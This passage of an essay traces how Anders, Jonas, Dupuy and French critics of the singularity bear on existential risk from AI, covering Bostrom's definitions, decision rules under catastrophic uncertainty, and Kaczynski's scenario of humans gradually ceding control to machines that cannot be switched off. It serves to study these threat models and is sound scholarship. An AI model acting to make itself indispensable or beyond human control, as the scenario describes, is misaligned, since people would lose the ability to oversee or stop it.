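Anders used a story about General Douglas MacArthur to show where the shame and the gap lead. As Political Theology Network retells it, MacArthur, a celebrated commander in the Second World War, lost his power to decide strategy in Korea to an "electronic brain". The machine was supposed to calculate from all the data, or, as Anders stressed, all the data that could be fed into it. In *Passivität im Kostüm der Aktivität*, Maschewski and Nosthoff (2018) trace Anders's remarks on feeding the "Electric Brain" to the 1956 volume and confirm that they refer to the Korean War.

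The story is doubtful as military history. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after the general publicly opposed the policy of limiting the Korean War. The usual accounts of that quarrel are about Truman and his advisers, who did not need a computer to overrule him.

The argument doesn't depend on the example of the general, however. In the essay on the bomb, Anders called computers "oracle machines" that take over responsibility while the person standing beside them, half grateful and half triumphant, washes his hands of it. In a passage that Maschewski and Nosthoff quote, he explains that the machine turns the question of what one ought to do into a question of the correct move, as in chess, and what was forbidden becomes merely incorrect. The answer leaves out anything that nobody has turned into data.

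When a hospital lets a program rank patients for surgery, the surgeons sign the list, but if a family asks who decided, each surgeon can truthfully point to the ranking. This problem can arise even if the program works perfectly. Alignment researchers usually ask whether a program does what its makers intend, and this one does. Anders asked whether anybody still feels responsible for the outcome. Writers on gradual disempowerment have since taken up a similar problem, but practical tests of AI systems rarely measure it.

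### The future as an optimisation problem

Hecker takes the premises of existential risk research further than researchers in the field usually do. Sooner or later a meteorite, a supervolcano or the death of the sun would kill everyone. Technology could in principle prevent each of these outcomes, for instance by deflecting the meteorite or settling other planets, so a natural disaster becomes a failure to prepare. The physicist David Deutsch openly accepts this conclusion. He writes that people once froze to death on top of the means of making a fire, and he calls the distinction between natural disasters and disasters of ignorance parochial.

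But the field also regards technology as the largest source of risk in the near future, so humanity can neither stop nor rush its development. It can only choose a safer order of inventions, an approach Bostrom calls differential technological development. Yudkowsky, for example, argued in 2008 that friendly superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. Hecker concludes that the future of humanity has become a technical optimisation problem, in which politics and ethics serve only to get the order right.

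This conclusion depends heavily on Bostrom's 2009 conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Hecker notes that this is close to Ellul's view that the individual inventor hardly matters. The conjecture rules out a society that continues most research but permanently leaves one thing undone. It may be false. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born, although thirty years is short for a claim about the long run. Yudkowsky and Soares now want a treaty to stop people from building superintelligence, so Hecker's description no longer fits the whole field.

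Hecker uses Anders to show what happens to people in this kind of planning. If dangerous technologies become cheap, one person may eventually be able to kill everybody. Yudkowsky put the worry as a mock law: the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by a point every year and a half. Phil Torres, another writer on existential risk, proposed studying people who might want to destroy it. Bostrom discussed global surveillance, and the Oxford ethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu considered drugs or genetic changes to improve moral character. Hecker regards all this as Promethean shame turned into policy. In his reading, these writers treat the machine as neutral and so find the fault in human beings, who must be adapted to it. Unlike older utopians, who wanted to perfect people, they want to improve people so that humanity can survive.

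That exposes a real oversight, but it doesn't discredit every safeguard. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders for dangerous viruses without changing anyone's character. Planners go wrong when they assume that human nature can be changed but the spread of a technology can't. They should at least ask whether it would be easier to do without the technology.

Hecker also disputes the belief in existential risk research that almost no one else has studied its subject. Hecker grants that studying all possible causes of extinction under one concept is new. But Anders and Arendt had already asked how living with the possibility of extinction affects people in the present, which existential risk research has largely left aside. Arendt argued that modern technology was no longer like carpentry, in which someone makes an object to a plan. She called it action into nature, because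 people start processes whose results they cannot foresee. This describes training an AI system rather well. Hecker is right about the intellectual history, but none of the five premises depends on existential risk researchers having been the first to study extinction.

### Faith in the singularity

The last chapter of the thesis turns to AI and asks whether belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning based on faith instead of reasons. Hecker finds older ideas in the debate. The fear of superintelligence echoes Heidegger's fear of thinking that calculates everything and reflects on nothing, while the hope for it resembles Anders's image of wings without Icarus. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, described his company's aim as "solving intelligence, and then using that to solve everything else". Hecker thinks that speculation about what AI could ultimately do is really about whether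 technology could replace humanity, and whether it could reproduce freedom, agency and value.

The answer to Hecker's question depends on which belief is at issue. Kurzweil expects people to live on by uploading their minds. That depends on a view of personal identity that no experiment can settle, so faith seems a fair word for it. The expectation that machines will exceed people at almost every mental task can be checked against the machines' performance, and the evidence for it has grown a great deal since 2018. The existential risk argument relies only on this second expectation. It requires machines that plan and act effectively, whether or not they have freedom or understand value. The charge of faith therefore has some force against the hopes people invest in AI, but applying it to the argument about superintelligence would be a misreading.

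### Calamity Theory

*Calamity Theory* (2021), by Joshua Schuster, a literary scholar at Western University in Canada, and Derek Woods, also uses continental philosophy to criticise existential risk research. The podcast The Good Robot summarises their objections to the dreams and fears of transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technical means. They object that it ranks human intelligence above all other species, treats genocides as less important than mass extinctions and speculates about the future without any sense of history. They want people to reduce risk through cooperation and participation in social and ecological questions.

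The objection about genocide is the most serious. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, the worst catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The idea comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all future generations from existing.

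Extinction can be worse than genocide without making genocide unimportant. But the comparison can become dangerous if the loss of the future has almost infinite weight, because a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction then outweighs any atrocity that leaves survivors. Writers on existential risk don't have to accept this reasoning. Hecker mentions Samuel Scheffler and Partha Dasgupta, who argue that extinction would be worse than any other outcome even without counting the effects on future generations. An AI system that killed everyone alive would be a catastrophe by almost any ethical standard, including that of Schuster and Woods.

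### The ideal inside the definition

Bostrom's 2013 wording of the definition of existential risk, quoted in Hobson's *Existential security* (2023), covers both extinction and the destruction of intelligent life's "potential for desirable future development". Critics suspect that "desirable" contains an ideal, and Bostrom's explanation supports them. He measures development against technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum, and he counts permanent stagnation below that level as an existential catastrophe.

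If people settled at roughly the technical level of 2026, with good medicine and no wars, and lived like that for ten million years, this would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's standard, even if billions of them led happy lives. Many people would disagree, and Heidegger would have reserved the word "catastrophe" for the point of maximum technological control. Bostrom's standard also affects policy. If superintelligence is necessary for technological maturity, permanently banning it would be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who proposes such a ban to prevent extinction has to justify accepting one catastrophe to avoid another.

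Bostrom answers partly that a society without advanced technology will eventually fall victim to some natural disaster. His better reply is that people don't yet know what is ultimately valuable and should keep their options open until they do. Permanent stagnation would close off those options, while a technologically mature civilisation could still decide to live simply.

This argument is unconvincing if, as Heidegger and Anders thought, technology changes what people can want as well as what they can do. Hecker quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who expected human nature to be the last part of nature to surrender to Man, and asked who would then have won. People who had remade their own desires could still formally choose a simple life, but might be unable to see why anyone would.

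Later work on existential risk removed technology from the definition. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They imagined a world dictatorship that lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. They argued that the catastrophe happens when the dictators take power, rather than at the eruption, because most of the value is lost then. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord instead defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and left open what people should do with that potential.

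These revisions answer the complaint about maturity but not the whole objection. Nobody can say how much value an event has destroyed without some view of what is valuable, and Hecker adds that the broader wording makes it hard to decide which events count. *Democratising Risk*, a critique from within the field, proposes separating the analysis of human extinction from the ethics of different forms of society. That seems the right solution, because researchers can study what might kill everyone without first agreeing on an ideal civilisation. The ideal hidden in the definition is therefore a flaw, and a serious one in arguments about permanent bans, but it does not change the danger of extinction from AI.

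### Whether the study of risk adds to the danger

Heidegger's remark about technological behaviour implies a more radical objection. If the danger lies in treating the world as something to manage, people who calculate and manage the risk of extinction are spreading that danger. Hecker finds that existential risk research closely fits Heidegger's description, but also that Heidegger's position leaves nothing to do.

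Anders had already protested against this. In his notes on Heidegger, he wrote that in a time of camps and the bomb, the real task was to save human beings, not being. The history of nuclear testing supports him. In 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests. Their results helped the campaign for the 1963 treaty, under which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. Technical study of a danger had led governments to use a technology less. A follower of Heidegger could reply that the treaty is also a form of management, but then every possible action would confirm the theory. Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous had the same problem.

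One can still make the more modest claim that people who study a risk technically will tend to think of technical answers. *Democratising Risk* warns of "response risk", the danger that the field will recommend measures that do more harm than good, and points to many historical precedents. Global surveillance is an obvious candidate for such a measure, because a government that could watch every laboratory could also watch all its opponents, and might become the permanent dictatorship that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined.

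The plan to use moderately capable AI systems to align stronger ones also fits Heidegger's pattern, since people would be responding to problems with one instrument by building another. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan for other reasons. Heidegger's philosophy can't settle whether the plan would work, but it does give researchers a reason to estimate the harm each safeguard could do and to compare each safeguard with not building the system.

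## 1979 to 2012: Jonas and Dupuy on how to reason about catastrophe

Hans Jonas studied with Heidegger in the same years as Anders and, like him, left Germany in 1933. He agreed with both men that older ways of thinking could not cope with modern technology, but he also wanted a rule that people could act on. He published one in 1979 in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (*The Imperative of Responsibility*). Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher at the École polytechnique and Stanford, started from Jonas's book and asked why people who know a disaster is coming do so little about it. Jonas and Dupuy thought that when human survival was at stake, it was wrong to begin by estimating how likely a disaster is, as existential risk researchers usually do.

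### The heuristics of fear

Jonas argued that for most of history people could ignore the distant future and still behave well. But modern technology has effects that last for centuries, so people now have a duty to think about them, although nobody can predict them reliably.

Jonas proposed the heuristics of fear, a method of imagining possible disasters in detail to find out what they would destroy. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes his reason: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." For example, parents who read about a drug that would keep their children obedient for life might recoil before they could say why. They might then ask what repelled them and discover how much they value a child's freedom to disagree. They could learn this even if such a drug were unlikely ever to exist.

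Jonas meant a fear that people have to cultivate, unlike the fear they feel when they meet an armed robber. Most people feel little about harm to strangers three centuries from now, so he thought they had to form a clear idea of it and then train themselves to fear it. Anders had wanted people to do similar exercises to overcome their blindness to apocalypse. But Jonas worried more about gradual damage from growing production, consumption and population than about nuclear war, which he thought ordinary fear could help prevent.

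Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, called his rule for decisions the "prevalence of the bad over the good prognosis". If an action might destroy humanity, a well-founded bad forecast outweighs an equally well-founded good one. One reason was that evolution proceeds by many small steps, so its mistakes are small, whereas technology takes a few enormous steps and leaves little time to correct them. Technical projects also gain momentum. Jonas wrote that people are free to take the first step but become slaves at the second, which is close to Ellul's view that technical progress is irreversible. Finally, anyone who wants to redesign human beings relies on a human ability to judge what is better, and Jonas thought it inconsistent to trust that ability while gambling with it.

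### What people may stake on a bet

Jonas then compared action to gambling with other people's property. He thought everyone does this to some extent, because both acting and doing nothing can harm others. A national leader may even risk the whole nation in a war, since the rest of humanity would survive if the nation fell. But the leader may do so only to avert a terrible future, never to win a splendid one, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

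Jonas argued that a patient may choose a promising cure that could kill him, but nobody may take the same gamble with humanity. Future people have not agreed to it, and Jonas thought it almost insane to suppose that they would. He concluded that people must never stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole", and that humanity should prefer poor remedies that keep it alive.

Jonas's rule resembles Pascal's wager, in which a person gives up the brief pleasures of life for a chance of eternal happiness. Jonas objected that even a short life is infinitely valuable compared with nothing, so Pascal's gambler also risks an infinite loss. He presented his own rule as a duty, not a calculation of advantage.

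The word "essence" makes the duty very broad, because almost any large change in how people live might count as a threat to it. Jonas's politics are also troubling, because he considered whether a benevolent tyranny or a useful lie to the public might be necessary to prevent ecological disaster. Dinneen reads these passages as examples of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten readers into changing while they still have a choice. If so, readers who suspect Jonas of frightening them on purpose will probably discount his other warnings.

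### Knowing without believing

Dupuy's *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) is subtitled *Quand l'impossible est certain*, "when the impossible is certain". Delannoy, who reviewed it for the journal Futuribles, traces its initial inspiration to Ivan Illich. The book mainly criticizes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty must not delay proportionate measures against grave and irreversible damage. The principle implies that people fail to act because they don't know enough. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy replied that they often know enough but don't believe what they know.

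Dupuy's example is the philosopher Henri Bergson, who remembered that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When the war came, Bergson was struck by how easily it became part of ordinary life. Dupuy argues that people think of the future as open and therefore as unreal. A catastrophe seems possible to them only once it has happened, so if they prevent it, it never seems possible and their efforts look wasted. He also cites a researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think a solution exists.

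Anyone who warns of a disaster therefore faces a paradox, because the warning has failed if the disaster comes and looks foolish if it doesn't. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy quotes Jonas's defence of alarmists: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) criticises the French "collapsologists", who expect industrial society to break down, but still regards the prophet of doom as essential.

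Jonas's defence is sound, but people whose warnings were wrong can use it too. Evidence can sometimes show whether a warning helped prevent a disaster or was mistaken. After governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, scientists could calculate what those chemicals would otherwise have done, but nobody could make a similar calculation for a superintelligence that was never built.

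### The future as a fixed point

Dupuy found a solution to the paradox in a story by Anders. Noah, tired of warning people about the flood, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that they are the dead he is mourning. They ask when the catastrophe happened, and he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark so that his prophecy "may become false". Noah's warnings of a possible flood had been ignored, but the carpenter acts when Noah speaks of it as something that has already happened.

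Dupuy distinguishes two ways of thinking about time. In "occurring time", the future branches like a tree. People choose one branch, and the disaster they avoid remains something that could have happened. In "projected time", they treat the future as fixed, like the past. Their expectations affect their actions, which produce the future. A forecast holds only if it still comes true after everyone has heard it and reacted. Dupuy calls such a forecast a fixed point.

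After the war, French economic planners published a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to act on it. If steelmakers and car manufacturers both believed that the country would soon make twice as many cars, they would build the factories needed to make them.

Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying is a method of treating a future catastrophe as fixed so that people act to prevent it. But people who believed the forecast would prevent the catastrophe and so make the forecast false. To avoid this contradiction, Dupuy adds the words "barring an accident". The catastrophe stays in the future with a very small weight, ε (epsilon). Prevention then works with probability 1 − ε, but only as long as ε is greater than zero. In nuclear deterrence, for example, missiles would frighten nobody if every government were certain that none would ever be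 launched.

Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, illustrate the method with the head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that an attack on the city was inevitable and that his job was to make sure it didn't happen. Bombers killed 52 people there in July 2005. His remark makes sense without a new theory of time. If terrorists attempt ten attacks a year and each has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is over 99 per cent, even though the police could have stopped any one of them. Dupuy is persuasive about why people ignore warnings and how imagining a disaster as certain affects them, but people can imagine a disaster that way without believing that the future is fixed.

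### A project with a 1 per cent chance of extinction

Suppose only one laboratory can build a machine that would save 200 million people from early death but has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth.

An expected value calculation multiplies each outcome by its probability. The machine saves 198 million lives on average (99 per cent of 200 million) and kills 80 million (1 per cent of 8 billion), so the laboratory should build it. But if extinction also prevents 100 billion future people from living, the expected loss rises to 1.08 billion lives and the laboratory should refuse. The break-even risk of extinction is about 2.4 per cent if only living people count, and about 0.2 per cent if future people do too. The answer therefore depends on whether to count future people, which is a moral question that statistics can't settle.

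In 2002, Bostrom proposed maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If refusing is completely safe, the laboratory should refuse, and the 200 million lives make no difference. But if refusing leaves humanity facing a 3 per cent risk from plagues and wars that the machine would remove, building is the better choice. Bostrom offered this as a rule of thumb.

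Jonas would reject the machine without calculating the odds, because it might destroy humanity, and humanity can survive without the improvement of saving 200 million people. This is hard to tell someone who will die of a curable disease. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, nevertheless defends Jonas's rule on grounds that someone who cares only about consequences could accept. People judge such gambles badly, so they may do better over time if they never take them. After seventy projects with the same risk as this one, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of still existing.

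Dupuy's method does not give a direct yes or no. He would have people imagine the world after the machine has killed everyone, treat that future as something that will happen, and then act to prevent it, which probably means refusing. But if the laboratory cancels the project and nobody can ever revive it, ε falls to zero and, by Dupuy's own account, the method stops working. The method suits dangers that people have to live with, such as nuclear arsenals, better than it suits a single decision.

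The answers change with the risk, and when a less careful rival will build the machine if the laboratory doesn't.

| Method | Risk of one in a million | No usable estimate | Own risk 1%, rival's risk 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Build, unless vast numbers of future people count | No answer without an invented figure | Build first |
| Bostrom's rule | Refuse, unless the machine reduces other risks by more | No answer without an invented figure | Build first |
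| Jonas's rule | Refuse if the danger is well founded | Refuse if the danger is well founded | No clear answer |
| Dupuy's method | No threshold at which the danger becomes negligible | Imagine the disaster and prevent it | No way to choose between two stable futures |

If the risk of human extinction is one in a million, the expected loss among living people is 8,000 lives. But Bostrom suggested in 2013 that the Earth alone could support 10 million billion future lives. If so, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, and the laboratory should refuse.

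Jonas avoids this arithmetic but still has to say which dangers are well founded. He excluded mere fantasies but gave no threshold. Rendall discusses the possibility that television broadcasts might attract hostile aliens, which is conceivable but a poor reason to stop broadcasting. He recommends limiting Jonas's rule to a few dangers with a well-understood cause, such as climate change and nuclear war. That seems sensible, but it still requires someone to judge likelihood.

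When a laboratory has a rival, both calculations favour building first, because a 1 per cent risk from its own system is better than a 3 per cent risk from the rival's. But the rival may make the same calculation with the figures reversed. Each laboratory thinks it is the careful one, so both hurry, which raises the risk from both. Jonas's rule forbids building, but refusing still leaves humanity at risk from the rival. He allowed people to risk everything to save what they cannot do without, yet he forbade any means that could destroy humanity, even to save a nation. A follower of Jonas would presumably look for a way to stop both laboratories, as people who call for a pause in AI development now do.

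Dupuy's theory helps explain how rival laboratories' expectations of each other affect what they build. Dupuy and Grinbaum complain that forecasters treat human decisions as outside factors, when those decisions depend partly on the forecasts. "The rival will build it anyway" is a forecast that can influence the decision it predicts. If both laboratories believe it, both build, and it comes true. If each can check that the other has stopped, both may expect restraint and hold back, so that expectation comes true as well. Both futures are fixed points, meaning that expecting them helps bring them about, but the theory doesn't explain how to get from one to the other.

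### Bill Joy reads Kaczynski

The two traditions first met over this problem in April 2000, in the American magazine Wired. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, describes how he came to fear his own field. In the autumn of 1998, he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and received part of the draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage troubled him most, and Kurzweil revealed only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

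The passage shows that Kaczynski had read Ellul closely. In it he assumed that machines would one day do everything better than people can. He thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complex for people to run and switching the machines off would "amount to suicide". He didn't expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. If people did keep control, he thought, a small elite would have it, and might exterminate everyone else or keep them as contented domestic animals.

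This is gradual disempowerment, described long before the term existed. The software firm in Nantes that can't delete its agents without losing its customers is at an early stage of the same process. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Joy's essay never mentions Ellul, so the idea reached Silicon Valley attributed to a murderer instead of to Ellul, who had not called for violence against engineers.

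Joy added his own worry that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, and that a small group might need only knowledge to make them. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 per cent risk of human extinction. He doubted that defensive technology would help, because a system of tiny machines built to protect living things might attack them instead. He proposed "relinquishment", a decision to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

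Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy had anticipated this objection, pointing out that the United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally and that an international ban followed in 1972. The precedent was weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years.

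The history of the atomic bomb supports Joy's argument better. American physicists began work on the bomb partly because they feared that Hitler would get one first, which was a good reason to start, but they continued after Germany surrendered. According to Joy, a calculation at one stage put the chance that the first test would destroy the world at three in a million, though the physicist Edward Teller later ruled the danger out.

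Joy's forecasts have had mixed results. He expected machines that assemble objects atom by atom within twenty years, but nobody has built them. He also expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030, which many readers in 2000 would have thought less likely.

### Nanotechnology and engineers who want surprises

At a Stanford conference in 2005, Dupuy cited Joy's essay and the British astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century. The same year, Dupuy and the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum took up Joy's subject in their paper on nanotechnology. They were more interested in why engineers wanted tiny machines than in what the machines could do.

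Dupuy and Grinbaum found an answer in a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. He conjectured that beyond a certain level of complexity, the simplest description of what a thing does is the thing itself. An engineer could then no longer start with a function and design a structure to perform it, but would have to build the structure and see what happened. Dupuy and Grinbaum concluded that future engineers would know they had succeeded when their creations surprised them. In their account, people lose control of what they make "by design", rather than by mistake like the sorcerer's apprentice.

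The description fits large AI models better than it fits most nanotechnology, because the makers of these models have to test them to find out what they can do. Alignment researchers regard this opacity as a problem that better tools might solve. Dupuy and Grinbaum suggest that it also makes the method attractive, because a system that only did what its designers had foreseen would be far less useful. The tension they identify is real, though it supports the premise that nobody can reliably give a machine the right goals.

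Their remedy was "ongoing normative assessment". A society would keep revising its picture of the future, and its standards for judging that picture, as a technology changed, instead of approving the technology once. They did not say who would have the power to halt a project if the future it expected looked bad. Dupuy seems to have written little about AI since 2022, so his readers have mostly had to apply this method to AI themselves.

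### Invented probabilities

Dupuy objects to existential risk research mainly because of the probabilities it assigns. In the 1920s, the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes distinguished risk, which people can measure from past frequencies, from uncertainty, which they can't. Insurers can measure the risk of a house fire from records of thousands of fires, but there are no such records for human extinction. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to assign a probability to anything by treating probability as a person's degree of belief. Dupuy thinks this approach hides the difference between knowledge and guesswork.

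He also denies that more research would always help. Ecosystems can absorb damage for a long time and then collapse suddenly, so the warning may come too late. In technical systems, small early accidents can grow until they determine the direction of development. Nobody can predict a future discovery in detail without already having made it.

Dupuy and Grinbaum also cite an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds ten red balls and ten black ones, while another holds twenty red and black balls in unknown proportions. People can choose an urn and bet on either colour. Savage's theory implies that the second urn is at least as good a bet, but most people prefer the first. The experiment shows that people dislike unknown odds, but not that they are right to, and Dupuy and Grinbaum themselves call the preference irrational.

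Rendall replies that people have to act on the best estimates they have. He imagines a homeowner with two advisers. One puts the yearly risk of fire at one in ten thousand, the other at one in a thousand, and the homeowner thinks the first has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the second 40. If insurance would be worth $500,000 after a fire, it is worth about $230 a year, so the homeowner can sensibly buy a policy for $200 without knowing which adviser is right. But the advisers could consult records of fires, and no such records exist for superintelligence.

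Existential risk researchers have conceded part of the objection. In 2002, Bostrom described his estimate of a risk of at least 25 per cent as a subjective opinion. In 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten, but warned that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. In 2010, Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when scientists calculate a tiny risk, the chance that their calculation is flawed may be much larger than the risk. Yudkowsky used "Pascal's mugging" to name a problem in which a stranger demands money by threatening a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying, though his own case for stopping AI rests on a high probability of disaster.

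Researchers in the field therefore know that their numbers are weak, but knowing this does not always make the numbers safe to use. In the laboratory example, an estimate of 1 per cent that might be three times too high or too low could mean anything from 0.3 to 3 per cent. The break-even point for living people was 2.4 per cent, so the laboratory should build if the risk is 0.3 per cent and refuse if it is 3 per cent. Dupuy identified a blind spot in decisions that depend on differences this small, such as when a company argues that its own machine would be slightly safer than a rival's. His objection weakens the general case for concern about AI much less, because a 3 per cent chance of extinction and a 30 per cent chance are both far higher than any government would knowingly accept from a power station.

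## 2013 to 2021: French writers treat the singularity as a myth

Dupuy objected to the probabilities that Bostrom and his colleagues gave for human extinction. Most French writers of the following decade did not discuss probabilities, because they thought the event was a myth. They usually called it the singularity, and many thought superintelligence meant the same thing.

### Kurzweil reached French readers first

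Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in French in 2007 as *Humanité 2.0*, subtitled "the Bible of change". Philosophers such as Dominique Lecourt and Jean-Michel Besnier were already writing about the "posthuman". In *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique*, Kammerer (2013) noticed that nearly all French writers on the singularity discussed the idea with detachment. The philosophers analysed it as a type of prophecy and looked for what it revealed about its believers, but seldom asked whether it might happen. Kammerer also mentions Jürgen Habermas, who had dismissed the subject as "adolescent speculations".

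When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in English in 2014, French readers grouped it with Kurzweil's work on the singularity. *Les stratégies industrielles de la singularité*, a 2015 blog series, cites it together with a book by Kurzweil as a source for the singularity thesis. Dunod published the French translation in the autumn of 2017. Earlier that year, Ganascia (2017) placed Bostrom among the prophets of the singularity in *Le mythe de la Singularité*. The publisher's blurb, preserved in Readzis' *Le mythe de la singularité*, names Bostrom straight after Kurzweil and calls the whole movement a new millenarianism, after the belief in a coming thousand-year reign of Christ.

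Jean-Gabriel Ganascia was himself an AI researcher. He had been a professor of computer science in Paris since 1988 and led a research team on machine learning, according to *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*, published by the CNRS, France's national research organisation. In September 2016 he became chairman of the CNRS's ethics committee. His scepticism was close to official opinion. When the French parliament held hearings on AI, he was the first expert to speak at the first round table, according to the record from OPECST, its office for assessing science and technology. The resulting report, by de Ganay and Gillot (2017), was titled *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For an artificial intelligence that is controlled, useful and demystified").

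### A god made by engineers

Kammerer, then at the Sorbonne, was the exception among the philosophers. He started from the work of the Australian philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 had put Good's intelligence explosion into three steps. One day there will be a machine as intelligent as a human being. If so, there will be a machine more intelligent than any human being. If that happens, there will be a machine as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice. Kammerer found each step plausible, though he admitted that he was assuming the conclusion more than defending it.

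Chalmers had listed four possible outcomes for humanity: extinction, isolation from the machine, life as its inferiors, or integration with it. Kammerer thought nobody could reasonably assign them probabilities, and he chose to explore the consequences of integration. He suggested that if people could move their minds into durable machines, they might live for millions of years. The superior machine might even bring back the dead. It could calculate the Earth's past from its present state, and use events with known dates, such as the fall of the Bastille on 14 July 1789, to choose between possible pasts. Kammerer concluded that even a materialist atheist should take seriously the possibility that engineers will one day produce something like a god.

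Kammerer asked his readers to accept only that the chance of a machine reviving the dead was not negligible, but his argument depends on seven steps. The first three are Chalmers's, and the rest are integration, a person who survives the transfer, enough information about the dead, and a machine willing to revive them. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all seven would be about 21 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be below 1 per cent. Bostrom's argument needs only the early steps and a machine with the wrong goal. Kammerer set extinction aside, but he treated the claim as something that could be true or false, which few French philosophers did in the years that followed.

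### Moore's law and the date of 2045

Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil extended this curve and similar ones to reach his date of 2045. Ganascia objected that a past trend is not guaranteed to continue, and that engineers cannot shrink transistors for ever. Leroux and Larivée (2025), who restate his case from the University of Montreal in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, add that believers in the singularity contradict themselves when they trust the curve to continue smoothly and then predict a sudden break in history. The neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari, who reviewed Ganascia's book enthusiastically, complains in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers* (2017) that such forecasts leave out wars, famines and global warming, any of which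 could end a trend.

The objection is right about the date. Chips could double in power fourteen times between 2017 and 2045, which would make them about 16,000 times as powerful, but the curve has no special point in 2045 or any other year.

The charge of contradiction is weaker, because Chalmers's version allows machines to take over the design work. Suppose that people need two years to double the machines' speed. Machines that run twice as fast might then need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after it, and so on. These periods add up to four years, so speed would grow without limit within that time if physics allowed it. A regular process can therefore end in a break. But the argument assumes that the whole job speeds up in proportion, which is doubtful because somebody still has to build the factories and test the chips.

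None of this weakens Bostrom's argument much, because he did not derive a date from Moore's law. He reported surveys in which the typical researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, and he warned against relying on them. Leroux and Larivée recount that in 2022 the heads of Nvidia and Intel, which both sell chips, disagreed about Moore's law within days of each other. Nvidia's declared it dead and Intel's declared it alive. Meanwhile, AI kept improving because companies bought many more chips, ran them in parallel and found better ways to train models.

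### Computing power and intelligence

Ganascia's second complaint was that Kurzweil confuses computing power with intelligence. A faster machine does the same thing sooner. Leroux and Larivée cite his example of a program that finds tumours in X-rays. The program depends on what doctors already know, and a faster chip would not add to that knowledge.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers intelligence from a graph of transistor counts. But Bostrom distinguished a mind that is merely faster than a human one from a mind that is better, and he thought either could be dangerous. A machine with only the ability of a good engineer, working a thousand times as fast, would do a thousand years of engineering in a year. It would have a large advantage over its human rivals even though the difference was only one of quantity.

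Experience has also made the distinction between quantity and quality less sharp. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the errors of language models fell smoothly as computing power, data and model size increased. As the models grew, they learned to translate, write programs and solve school mathematics without anyone programming each skill separately. More computing power was not enough alone, but it mattered far more than most sceptics of 2017 expected.

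Ganascia never said that machines had a fixed limit. In The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he recalled the conjecture on which researchers founded the field in 1956, that people can describe every mental function precisely enough to program it. He wrote that nothing in sixty years had proved or disproved it, and he thought machines already exceeded human faculties in most fields. But he warned against impatience. In 1958 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A ten-year-old child beat a computer in 1965, and no computer defeated the world champion in a match until 1997.

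### Machines that keep to their objectives

Ganascia was calm about the conjecture even though it may be true. He argued in The UNESCO Courier that machines pose no existential threat because they "do not have a will of their own" and remain subject to the objectives people assign to them.

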